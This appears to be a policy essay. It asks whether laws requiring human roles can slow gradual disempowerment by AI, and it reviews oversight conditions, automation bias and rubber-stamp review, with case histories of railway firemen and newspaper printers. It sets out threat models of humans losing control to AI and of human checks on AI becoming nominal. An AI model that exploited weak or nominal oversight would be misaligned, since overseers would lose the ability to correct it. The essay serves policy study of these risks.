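# Can Law Keep People in Charge? Legally Required Human Roles as a Brake on Gradual Disempowerment by AI

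## How people could lose influence to AI, and which laws keep them in place

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people bit by bit, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and other researchers put the idea forward under that name in January 2025. Many existing laws hinder this replacement, though most were written for other reasons. For example, a pharmacy must have a pharmacist and an airliner must have two pilots, even if a machine could do their work. A human-role rule is a law, or a contract the law enforces, that requires a person to hold a role, do a task or make a decision that a machine could take over. Whether these rules can slow the loss of influence depends on whether the person in the role still decides anything, and on how long the rule lasts once a machine can do the work.

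### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that economies, states and cultures serve people, as far as they do, partly because people deliberately influence them. People vote and choose what to buy, and a government or firm that ignores them loses office or customers. The other reason is that these systems depend on people. A firm cannot run without workers, so it has to pay them and keep them tolerably content. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a culture needs people to write its songs and pass on its habits. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it works without anyone using it deliberately.

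AI gradually removes firms' and states' dependence on people. A firm that replaces some of its staff with a cheaper system gains an advantage over its rivals, who then have reason to do the same, and each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and so less influence as consumers. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens healthy, educated or supportive. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil money, are a precedent, because their rulers can neglect the population with less risk to their revenue than rulers who depend on taxpayers.

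Government offers the clearest example of how people could lose influence to AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the American executive's human workforce as one of the main checks on it. Soldiers and civil servants have values that differ from the president's, owe obedience to the law, and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have reason to refuse an unlawful order. An AI system doing the same work would have no such reason unless somebody built one in.

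Losses in one domain also speed up losses in the others. Companies with great economic power can shape laws and public debate, and the changed laws and habits then make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become practically irreversible, so they class it as an existential risk. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in its summary *Gradual disempowerment* that people could lose control in this way even if every effort to stop AI from scheming for power succeeded. It also acknowledges that experts disagree about how serious the problem is.

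Shareholders would still own the companies that run on AI, so some critics expect a different disaster, in which power concentrates in a few people instead of leaving human hands altogether. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Human-role rules remain relevant under both objections. If power is concentrating in a few people, a civil service of people who can refuse orders becomes more valuable. And a human-role rule interrupts the adoption of AI whether or not AI keeps progressing, which raises the question of how long the interruption can last. The argument for gradual disempowerment is still a forecast from mechanisms, since no society has yet gone through the whole sequence.

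A human-role rule might slow the sequence by legally preserving dependence on people after the economic need for them has gone. Suppose an insurer owns a model that can settle every claim, but the law requires a doctor to approve each refusal. The insurer must still hire doctors, who earn wages, pay tax, see what the company refuses and can decline to sign. Legal dependence is more fragile than economic dependence because a legislature can abolish it with one vote. A nineteenth-century railway would have needed workers under any law. An employer who needs only a signature also doesn't need the signer's judgement. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps.

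### Five kinds of rule

*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists legal rules that require human involvement. Rinehart compiled them to correct a common belief among engineers that only AI's limited intelligence holds automation back. Rinehart estimates that people who need formal certification fill around a fifth of all jobs. With slight regrouping and the addition of copyright, the list covers five kinds of rule.

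- Rules about who may act. An electrician needs an occupational licence, which is government permission to practise, and a machine cannot apply for one. Rinehart regards this as the strongest form of exclusion. Licences can also catch technology that their drafters never imagined: a federal court upheld a North Carolina restriction under which drone operators who made maps and models were practising surveying without a licence.
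- Rules about who must be present, or staffing mandates. Rhode Island requires a grocery store to keep at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation.
- Rules about who decides. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence. Rinehart counts seven American states that in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.
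- Rules about who counts as the maker. In the United States, a picture that a program produces without a human author gets no copyright. Anyone may make such a picture; the law only withholds the reward.
- Rules about who answers for harm or error. Corporate officers have to certify regulatory filings, so a named person is responsible for the figures whatever software produced them.

Many roles combine several of these requirements. An airline pilot holds a licence, must be in the cockpit, decides whether to divert, and answers for the decision. The requirements differ in how easily an inspector can check them, and judgement is harder to check than attendance. Counting cashiers takes a minute, but it is much harder to find out whether a doctor thought about a diagnosis before confirming it.

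Lawmakers also have different reasons for wanting people in these positions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish the purposes a person working alongside a machine may serve. The person may correct errors or bias, give the public someone to hold accountable, or protect the dignity of those affected by a decision. "Friction" roles slow a process down, and "warm body" roles preserve a person's job. A rule can therefore achieve its drafters' purpose even if the person in the role decides nothing.

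### A job, a decision, and power over the system

Gradual disempowerment depends on how much the person keeps: a job, a decision, or power over the system. Keeping a job means keeping the post and the pay. Keeping a decision means that the person's judgement can change the outcome of a particular case. Keeping power over the system that produces the cases means being able to change the criteria it applies or the data it uses, or to stop it.

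Rhode Island's cashiers keep their jobs, but the law gives them no say in how the store operates. A doctor who reads the file before approving an insurer's refusal also gets to decide the claim. Yet the insurer still chooses the model, selects the claims that reach the doctor and sets the number of files per hour. Even if many doctors decide each claim conscientiously, they might never change the threshold for sending claims to them.

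A job can give people power indirectly. If the law forbids a machine to run without workers, they can stop it by striking, so their employer has to bargain with them. This is a small-scale example of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Workers have this power only if they organise and the employer cannot find substitutes. A rule that requires "a person" does not protect any particular worker, so an employer may be free to dismiss strikers and replace them.

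People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, predicts that workers will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from autonomous AI. Such teams may be cheaper or more skilled than unaided people, even where their output departs from what people working alone would value. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from human values while people were still employed to do it, so employment statistics would not show the change.

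### What makes a role meaningful

A role is meaningful if its holder has the information, time, competence, authority and incentive to reach a different result from the machine's. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a stricter but overlapping analysis in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes.

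Information means the facts of the case and some grasp of how the machine reached its answer. A doctor who sees only the word "refuse" and a confidence score has no basis for disagreeing. The British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks for both kinds of information in its 2026 draft guidance. According to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, a reviewer must consider the data behind the decision and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.

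The review has to come before the decision takes effect and last long enough for thought. Sterz and colleagues add that extreme haste can take away the reviewer's authority as well as their understanding, since nobody can use an override that is available for only a split second.

Competence is the ability to do the underlying task well enough to notice a mistake, and it can decay. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how a reviewer loses first-hand command of work that a machine has taken over. Reviewers may also fall behind because the machine improves. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly and the leading model of 2026 about 94%. Where the machine is that much better, even a diligent reviewer who overrides it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one, which weakens the case for a human role on grounds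 of accuracy. The disempowerment argument gives a separate reason for the role, the value of continued human influence, but preserving that influence may mean accepting some wrong decisions that the machine would have got right.

A person has authority when their objection changes what happens. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that the organisation ignores by default.

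The incentive to dissent is the condition that drafters of rules can most easily overlook, because a person with full power to object may still have good reason to keep quiet. In 2019 guidance, summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system. Workplaces often fall short of this. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal, says that social workers who use predictive software in child-welfare cases take the blame for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and also take the blame if they follow it and it discriminates. A reviewer who must write a report after every override, but none after an approval, has a further small, daily reason to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)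 recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, which evens out the effort.

### Automation bias and the rubber stamp

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it leads people to overlook problems the system failed to flag, or to act on wrong advice from it. The report cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected faulty AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. The bias predates modern AI by decades, and researchers documented it early in aviation.

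Sterz and colleagues observe that the bias is most likely with systems that perform well, because people can then rationally turn their attention elsewhere. Laziness explains little of it. If nothing bad happens for a while, people develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call "learned carelessness".

Suppose a model errs in one case out of 200, and a reviewer has 400 cases to check in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each. About two of those cases will be wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 99.5% of the time and finishes early, while a careful colleague works the full day to find two mistakes and may look slow to the manager. If the developer then halves the error rate, the careful reviewer finds one mistake a day and has even less reason to keep looking, so improving the model weakens the human check on it.

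The result is a rubber stamp, a required human approval that almost never changes the outcome because the approver does not exercise judgement. The ICO found something close to it among British employers. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores and has access to every applicant's answers, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates received a solely automated decision, even though a person clicked the button. The greens may have had a proper human assessment in the same process, so a single human role can be meaningful for only some of the people it covers.

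A low rate of overrides may mean only that the machine was usually right, so it does not by itself prove that a role is a rubber stamp. To find out, an organisation has to check how the reviewer handles cases in which the machine was wrong, for instance by auditing a sample of agreements, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends. Few laws require such checks. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act obliges the companies that supply high-risk systems to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, even though many of its causes lie elsewhere, including in how the organisation using the system arranges the work. A reviewer with 72 seconds per case can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) goes further and argues that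 oversight policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

### How a rule ends

The simplest way to end a required human role is for a legislature or regulator to repeal the requirement or, if it is in a contract, for the parties to negotiate its removal. Unions have sometimes accepted buy-outs, giving up a staffing rule in return for pay, pensions or guaranteed jobs for current members. Employers who want repeal tend to call the rule featherbedding, meaning that it keeps more workers on a job than the work needs.

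A law can stay in force while wider exceptions reduce what it covers. Before a reform in 2025, British law restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects on people much more tightly than it does now. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says organisations may make such decisions in a wide range of circumstances if they put safeguards in place. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes that the relaxation does not cover special category data, which includes health records. Some rules contain an exception from the start. The EU's AI Act requires two competent people to verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but exempts police, migration and border authorities where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

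People can lose influence without any change in the law, through compliance in name only. A person's role becomes nominal when they still hold it in law but no longer decide anything in practice. EPIC, an American privacy group, warned the ICO about the simplest version, in which a human presses a button while the system makes every decision that matters. This kind of loss is the hardest to put a date on. Repeal happens on a known day, but a reviewer may stop reading files months or years before anybody notices, and official records will still show an unbroken series of human approvals.

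The same questions apply to each of the nine cases below, beginning with the firemen whom American railways kept on diesel locomotives: what kind of rule was it; did it preserve a job, a decision or power over the system; which of the five conditions did the people in the required role meet; and how long did it last before one of these endings, if it has ended?

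## Firemen on diesel locomotives

For almost thirty years, American railways had to carry a fireman on nearly every diesel locomotive, although a diesel has no fire to tend. The requirement came mainly from contracts between the railways and the firemen's union, but some states also required a fireman by law. The railways made their first concerted attempt to end the requirement in 1956. In 1985 a presidential panel was still considering what to do about the last 5,000 or so jobs.

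The word "featherbedding" also comes from the American railways. According to railway lore, a freight crew complained about the hard bunks in their caboose, and a manager asked whether they wanted feather beds. Time magazine applied the word to the firemen's jobs in 1963. Congress had already passed laws against featherbedding in the 1940s.

### From steam to diesel

On a hand-fired steam locomotive, the fireman shovelled coal into the firebox. Between shovelfuls he watched the track from the left side of the cab, since the engineer sat on the right. He also called out signals and looked back along the train on curves. On engines with mechanical stokers or oil burners, he worked valves instead of a shovel, which left him more time to keep lookout. He took orders from the engineer and could stop the train in an emergency.

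A diesel locomotive needed no stoking, but somebody had to check the engine room behind the cab, and that person did not obviously have to be a fireman. Some early diesel passenger trains ran long distances with an engineer in the cab, mechanics in the engine room and no fireman. Emergency Board No. 70's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949) describes their safety and punctuality as quite satisfactory. An emergency board is a panel that the president appoints to investigate a railway dispute and recommend terms. Its recommendations are not binding, but neither side may strike or impose its own terms until 30 days after the report.

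The firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, set out to secure the job before diesels became common. It won its first contract in 1933 and several more in 1935 and 1936. In February 1937 most railways signed the National Diesel Agreement, which required a fireman on diesels hauling main-line passenger trains and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels. The fireman had to be "taken from the ranks of the firemen", so a railway could not use a mechanic or a brakeman instead.

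The railways gave up little at the time. According to figures they later gave Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), the large railways had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives in 1937, and six of the nine companies on their negotiating committee owned no diesels. The concession therefore covered about one locomotive in 200. A union leader told local officials that the agreement would create about 230 jobs immediately but would matter more as the railways bought more diesels. By April 1949 the railways were running 8,890 diesel units, and the concession was on its way to covering nearly all locomotives.

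In the 1940s the firemen's union asked for a second fireman on diesels, and the engineers' union asked for an assistant engineer. In 1943 an emergency board rejected both demands in general, but it recommended that on fast passenger trains with several diesel units the fireman should stay in the cab whenever the train was moving. Any extra person needed in the engine room as a result should also be a fireman. The board saw no such need on freight trains, because the head brakeman already rode in the cab and could watch the signals while the fireman was on patrol.

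The firemen's union tried again in 1949, asking for a second fireman on every diesel outside the yards. The railways put the cost at more than $40 million a year. Emergency Board No. 70 refused the request, partly because the extra wages would have used up much of what diesels saved. It also said that the change to diesels had not yet eliminated any engine crew jobs. The railways had gained from cheaper fuel, heavier trains and fewer stops.

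The firemen struck selected railways for six days in 1950. The national agreement that followed didn't give them a second fireman, but it extended the existing rule to light yard engines that the railways installed from then on. This was the furthest the rule ever reached. In 1956 the railways proposed to end the requirement on freight trains and in yards, then withdrew the proposal as part of a three-year truce. They revived it in November 1959, when the change from steam was nearly complete.

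### The commission, the Act and the award

Both sides agreed in 1960 to put the dispute before a presidential commission with five members from the railways, five from the unions and five from neither. It worked for 13 months and held 96 days of hearings. In its February 1962 report, the commission concluded that thousands of the firemen the railways had to employ were "not essential to the safety or efficiency of railroad operations". It recommended that railways hire no new firemen for freight trains and yards, keep those with at least ten years' seniority, and release the rest with pay and retraining. Firemen on passenger trains would stay. The railways accepted the report and the unions rejected it.

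Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963) narrowed the disagreement by pointing out that the railways claimed other crew members could do most of the fireman's work, not that this work was unnecessary. The board dealt with "the job" and "the individual" under separate headings. A railway could leave a fireman's post empty once it fell vacant, unless the union showed that this would endanger safety or overburden the rest of the crew. Firemen already in their posts would receive protection according to their length of service.

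The unions rejected these terms and President Kennedy's offer of a Supreme Court justice as arbitrator. With a national strike imminent, Congress passed Public Law 88-108 on 28 August 1963. The law banned the strike and sent the dispute to a seven-member panel, Arbitration Board 282, with two members from each side and three whom the president eventually appointed. This was the first time Congress had imposed arbitration in a peacetime labour dispute. Congress was reluctant to replace bargaining, so it limited the award to two years.

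The board issued its award on 26 November 1963. Its neutral members found "no evidence to support the charge, frequently and irresponsibly made" that firemen were being paid to do nothing. But they did not think this useful work justified requiring a fireman on every diesel. Each railway could list the freight and yard crews it thought could manage without one. The union could veto 10% of the listed crews in each district, and its choice was final. A yard engine could run without a fireman only if it had a working dead-man control, a device that stops the locomotive if the engineer lets go.

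The firemen's own treatment depended on how long and how regularly they had worked:

- Men with two years' service or less lost their jobs at once and received severance pay.
- Men with more than two years' service who had not worked in the past two years lost their rights without severance pay.
- Men with more than two years' service but only part-time earnings could take severance pay, or stay on with a right only to those jobs that the railways still had to fill.
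- Men with two to ten years' regular service kept their rights as firemen, but a railway could move them to comparable jobs in other crafts. It then had to guarantee their earnings for five years and pay their moving costs.

Most of the firemen could stay until they died, retired, quit or were offered a comparable job, as The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, explained in an editorial that December. The editorial said that the board had eliminated 90% of the jobs but would dismiss only 3,500 of 40,000 men, or about 9%. The railways could eventually eliminate most of the other posts by not replacing the men who left.

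The totals are harder to reconcile. Time put the number of firemen on freight and yard diesels at 33,000 in 1963. The Crimson's 40,000 may have been out of date, since it is close to the figure in *Railroads*, Time's article from the year before on the commission's report. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q. R. Co.* (1964), gave about 30,000. This is probably the best estimate of the jobs the award covered, because later figures also imply it. According to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), the railways had eliminated about 18,000 jobs, roughly 60% of those covered, by the time the award expired.

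By January 1964 both sides accepted that the jobs should go by attrition, meaning that the railways would not replace people who left. A fireman with a long career behind him could therefore finish it in the cab. Attrition is much easier to agree on than dismissal because the people who lose most are those who would have taken the job later, and they have no vote in the union. But it is a weak way of preserving human roles, since the roles disappear as the last protected workers retire.

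### State full-crew laws

The federal award did not apply to every fireman, because some states had laws fixing the minimum crew of a train. Legislatures had passed many of these full-crew laws before the First World War, as part of railway safety codes. Arkansas had two. Its 1907 law required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on freight trains of more than 25 cars, and its 1913 law required crews of six, including a fireman, for switching in certain cities. Short lines were exempt, including all 17 railways that ran only within Arkansas. The 1907 law covered ten of the 11 interstate companies.

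The railways challenged the Arkansas laws in court for more than half a century. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the 1907 law in *Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railway Company v. Arkansas* (1911) under the state's power to protect public safety, and it upheld the state's laws again in 1916 and 1931. After the 1963 award, the railways argued that Congress had overridden these laws. The Court disagreed in 1966, finding that Congress had known about the state laws and had not meant to displace them. An interstate train might therefore have to stop or slow down at the Arkansas border to pick up extra crew, and again on the way out to let them off.

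The railways had more success with the trial judge, who found that the laws had "no substantial effect on safety of operations" and struck them down. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision in 1968. It held that the evidence conflicted and that a judge should not weigh lives and limbs against the railways' costs when a legislature had already done so. Arkansas voters had decisively rejected repeal in a 1958 referendum.

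A full-crew law could protect firemen even after its repeal. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that if a state repealed its law after the award had expired, a railway could not use the award to remove firemen there. The award had never covered those crews, and the repeal came too late to bring them under it. The court explained this again in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

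Because the courts were unwilling to strike down the full-crew laws, the railways needed states to repeal them. In 1966 New York repealed two of its three full-crew laws but kept the one that required both an engineer and a fireman in the cab. California went further in *Labor Code section 6900.5*, which declares it the policy of the people of the state "that featherbedding practices in the railroad industry should be eliminated" and makes the federal award by Arbitration Board 282 effective in California. Under the section, no state law or regulator's order may prevent a railway from staffing its trains in accordance with the award, federal legislation, or an agreement with its employees.

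This last provision removed the state's minimum crew size without setting a new one. After that, crew sizes in California depended on national awards and on what the unions could win in bargaining. Congress allowed the arbitrators' decision to bind the railways for only two years, but the California statute giving effect to it is still in force more than sixty years later.

### From the award to the last firemen

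When the award expired on 31 March 1966, the union maintained that the 1950 agreement applied again, and struck 12 railways to enforce it until a court ordered the strikers back to work. In *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967), the D.C. Circuit rejected the union's position and held that the rules in force on the award's last day would continue until the parties changed them through the normal procedure. The expiry therefore did not restore the lost jobs, but it did end the railways' power to remove more under the award.

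About 20,000 firemen still worked on passenger, freight and yard locomotives in 1970. The union wanted to restore a large part of the 18,000 lost jobs. The railways told Emergency Board No. 177 that restoring all of them would raise the annual cost of firemen from $179 million to $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969. The railways had saved over a billion dollars since the award.

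In mediation the two sides nearly agreed to merge the fireman's and brakeman's work into a single job, protect the existing firemen and appoint no new ones. This had become feasible because the firemen's union had merged with three other railway unions in 1969, and the combined union represented nearly all the workers in both jobs. The talks broke down over portable radios. Emergency Board No. 177 recommended completing the agreement anyway and also asked the union to stop opposing the repeal of full-crew laws.

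The settlement of July 1972 made the fireman's job a training post for engineers. Under the United Transportation Union's training agreement, each railway had to run a programme to train firemen hired after 19 July 1972 and promote them to engineer. Such a post can be worth keeping even if the locomotive runs safely without it, because new engineers need somewhere to learn. In 1970 the union had blamed a shortage of engineers on the loss of firemen.

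The remaining posts took much longer to disappear. In June 1985 the union and the railways agreed that if further talks failed, arbitration would decide whether to abolish them. The union's rules gave each craft a veto, and the firemen's committees rejected the agreement by 46 votes to 43, although every other craft approved it. A new emergency board then recommended ending the jobs by attrition. The Los Angeles Times, in *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*, reported that about 5,000 were left. According to the panel, diesels had replaced the last steam engines 26 years earlier.

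### The evidence on safety

The union defended the fireman's job mainly on safety grounds. A second person in the cab could see signals or obstacles that the engineer had missed, and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The railways replied that the head brakeman could do both on freight trains. They did not dispute the need for a fireman on passenger trains, where only he and the engineer rode in the cab.

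Emergency Board No. 70 examined official reports of 96 collisions, derailments and crossing accidents involving diesels over about 14 years. The fireman had been in the cab in 77 of them (80%). The board took this as a sign that trains seldom depended on one person's eyes when danger arose. The 80% figure is weak evidence about whether the fireman prevented accidents. On freight trains, he spent about 30% of the running time in the engine room according to the union's trip reports, and about 14% according to the railways' studies. If his presence had made no difference, he would still have been in the cab for roughly 70% to 86% of accidents. The comparison is rough because the 96 accidents also include passenger trains. The board acknowledged that accidents a fireman had helped to avoid left no record.

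The reductions after 1963 were an imperfect natural experiment. Railway accidents rose between 1964 and 1966 as crews shrank. The union later presented statistical analyses linking the rise to the missing firemen, and medical testimony about the stress on engineers working without one. The railways answered that the rise had little or nothing to do with firemen. The trial judge in the Arkansas case found the statistics "not entirely satisfactory either way", and Emergency Board No. 177 did not find the union's new evidence compelling enough to depart from the view of every earlier panel.

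Similar evidence therefore led to opposite results, depending on which side had the burden of proof. The emergency boards expected the union to show that firemen were necessary, and it could not. In the Arkansas case, the railways failed because they had to show that the legislature's judgement was indefensible. Arbitration Board 282 came close to admitting that no study could settle the matter. It wrote that once a railway has met an adequate minimum of safety, how much more to require depends on "all the accompanying circumstances".

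### What the fireman decided

As a lookout, the fireman met most of the five conditions for a meaningful role. He had information because he could see the track and signals himself, and he had time to act on it except when he was in the engine room. He was competent at watching the road, and many firemen later became engineers, though on some early diesels he had only helped the mechanics with the machinery. He also had a strong incentive to speak up, since he would be in any crash himself.

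The fireman could warn the engineer and act in an emergency, but the engineer commanded the locomotive. The diesel had taken over the fireman's physical work but made no decisions for him to overrule, so the judgement left to him was a check on the engineer rather than on the machine. The contract therefore preserved a job that gave him a small share in decisions but no power over how the railway ran its trains.

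Even that share could be automated. The dead-man control did one part of the fireman's safety work, stopping the train when the engineer could not, and the award let a railway take the fireman off a yard engine once the engine had one. One Texas railway received its devices late and finished installing them about nine months after the award expired, but the D.C. Circuit still allowed it to remove its firemen.

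Together, the firemen could stop the trains, which gave them more influence than any of them had in the cab. Their 1950 strike won them a wider rule. In 1963 the threat of another strike brought in the president and then Congress. Congress considered a national stoppage so dangerous that it banned the strike and sent the dispute to arbitrators, whose award ended most of the firemen's jobs.

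## Newspaper typesetters and the laws against unneeded work

The arbitrators who ended most of the firemen's jobs still accepted that firemen did useful work. American newspaper printers had a rule much harder to defend. When an advertisement reached a newspaper ready to print, the printers set it in type again, corrected it, and melted the type down without using it, a practice they called "bogus". Congress passed laws against unneeded work in 1946 and 1947, but the Supreme Court held in 1953 that bogus was legal. New York's printers gave up their control over typesetting in 1974 in return for jobs for life.

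### How bogus worked

Newspapers at the time printed from metal type, which printers (also called typesetters or typographers) put together in the composing room. Their union, the International Typographical Union (ITU), had been trying to keep this work for its members since at least 1872. Publishers then paid by the piece, so printers immediately lost money when typesetting went elsewhere. In *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the practice known as bogus to the "mat", a cardboard mould of a finished advertisement. A newspaper could pour metal into the mat and print the advertisement without setting any type.

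Suppose a department store wants the same full-page advertisement in two newspapers, and the page takes ten hours to set. Printers at the first newspaper set the type and press a mat from it. The second newspaper gets the mat for little or nothing, casts the page and prints it. Under the union's rule, its printers must still set the whole page, usually within four days to three weeks. Time's *The Bogus Battle* describes printers also proofreading the type, correcting it and assembling it into final form before throwing it away. The advertisement has taken 20 hours of typesetting, and the second newspaper has paid for ten hours it didn't need.

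The second newspaper's printers gained ten hours' pay. The first newspaper also gained, because its competitor had to bear a similar cost instead of getting the page almost free. This helps explain why publishers agreed to the rule and kept it for decades.

Setting bogus, which was worthless duplicate type, usually took up 2% to 5% of the printers' time. An examiner for the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints of unfair labour practices, put the yearly cost at over $5,000 for a Rochester newspaper, about $50,000 for the Chicago Herald-American and about $150,000 for The New York Times. The newspapers would have spent some of this money on idle time anyway, since printers set bogus in slack periods and put real work first. But a backlog of bogus protected jobs, because the newspaper could not then cut its workforce or turn away suitable extra printers who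 applied.

### Two attempts at a ban

The first federal ban covered only broadcasting. The Lea Act of April 1946 made it a crime to coerce a radio station into employing more people than it needed "to perform actual services", or into paying for work that nobody would do. Offenders faced up to a year in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both. The Act's main target was James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, and people often called it the Petrillo Act.

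Petrillo tested the Act within weeks. WAAF, a Chicago station, filled 90% of its musical programming with records and employed three union members to handle the records. Petrillo demanded that it hire three more musicians, and when it refused, he withdrew the three it had. A federal judge ruled the Act unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Petrillo* (1947), holding that the wording about "the number of employees needed" was not too vague to enforce.

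The wording was still hard to apply when the case went to trial. In *United States v. Petrillo* (1948), the federal district court in Chicago found that WAAF did not need three more musicians, but acquitted Petrillo because prosecutors had not proved that he knew this. The station had called his demand unfair and talked of taking one extra musician, but had never told him that it had no work for them. An economist testified that WAAF did need three more, because its licence obliged it to serve the public and live music was part of that service. The judge instead measured need against the station's existing programme, which was nearly all records. The number of musicians a station needs depends on what kind of station it should be, and the Act gave no guidance on that.

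Congress wrote its second ban, in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, while the Lea Act was still before the Supreme Court. The House wanted to extend the Lea Act's test to every industry by forbidding unions to make employers take on more people than they "reasonably required". The Senate's negotiators refused. Senator Robert Taft, one of the bill's sponsors, thought it impracticable to let a board or court decide "that so many men are all right, and so many men are too many", a judgement courts would have had to make in hundreds of industries.

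Congress settled for a narrower rule, section 8(b)(6), which forbids unions from extracting pay from an employer for work that nobody has done or will do. Taft gave the example of a union that demands ten musicians and, if there is room for only six, insists on pay for the other four. He thought this was an easy case because a court would only have to check whether the four had worked.

### The ruling on bogus

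A publishers' association with more than 800 members filed a complaint about bogus with the National Labor Relations Board in November 1947. The Board dismissed the complaint, an appeals court agreed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in March 1953. Justice Burton, writing for the majority, called bogus "a wasteful procedure" but said the only question was whether Congress had banned it.

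Burton relied mainly on the wording and history of section 8(b)(6). The section covers pay for services that nobody performs, and the printers did set the type. Congress had also considered a ban on employing more people than a business required, but dropped it. Burton concluded that unions and employers could decide for themselves what work to pay for, including "made work", and how much to pay.

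Three justices dissented. Justice Douglas could not see how setting type only to throw it away was a service to the newspaper. Justice Clark, joined by the chief justice, proposed a test between the House's and the majority's, under which "services" would exclude tasks that are contrived and patently useless to the employer. The Board could apply this test to bogus without hiring efficiency engineers. Clark also complained that under the majority's reading, the statute became less effective as a practice became more wasteful.

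Clark's test would have worked for bogus, because nobody claimed that the newspapers needed the duplicate type. It would have helped much less with the firemen, because a fireman keeping a lookout was doing possibly useful work, and the dispute was over whether it was worth his wages.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Labor Relations Board v. Gamble Enterprises, Inc* (1953), which showed how easily a union could adapt to section 8(b)(6). Before the ban, the Palace Theater in Akron, Ohio, paid local musicians to stand by while travelling bands played. After it, the musicians' union stopped asking for stand-by pay and demanded that a local orchestra play overtures, intermissions and "chasers", the music played as the audience left. The theater didn't want this music either, but the Court held that the union could ask for it because the musicians were offering to play.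 Justice Jackson had accepted the ruling on bogus, an old custom of the trade, but he dissented here because he did not believe Congress had meant to stop only "those without sufficient imagination to invent some 'work'".

A court can find out fairly easily whether somebody worked, but to decide whether the work was needed, it has to judge how the business should run. The Taft-Hartley test, which depended on whether work was done, was therefore easy to apply and easy to evade. The Lea Act's test addressed the real issue, whether the work was needed, but a prosecution under it ended in acquittal even after the judge had found that the station did not need the extra musicians.

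A legislator who wants to require human work, rather than ban unneeded work, faces the same problem. A reviewer's click on "approve", like a page of bogus type, proves that somebody did the task but not that it affected anything.

### The New York agreement of 1974

The bogus rule was one small part of the printers' power. Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2021) reports that the ITU's Local 6 in New York effectively had a veto over automation. Even the composing-room foremen belonged to the union. The settlement of a 114-day newspaper strike in 1962–63 strictly limited the use of punched tape to run typesetting machines and banned layoffs caused by it. In 1965, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019), the publishers bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting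 computer, the union demanded half the wage savings. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that the publisher gave up the computer instead.

These victories hurt the weaker newspapers. Scott Sherman told WNYC Studios that the 1962–63 strike and the higher wages that followed contributed to the closure of the New York Herald Tribune. The Mirror closed within months of the strike. A union can enforce a staffing rule only at newspapers that are still in business, and when one closed, workers the rule did not cover lost their jobs too.

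By 1974 the technology had weakened the union's position. When printers at the Daily News began a slowdown that spring, managers found that they could produce the paper without them and locked them out for 18 days. The union could still bargain, because its contracts restricted the use of new machines and a long dispute would have been expensive for both sides.

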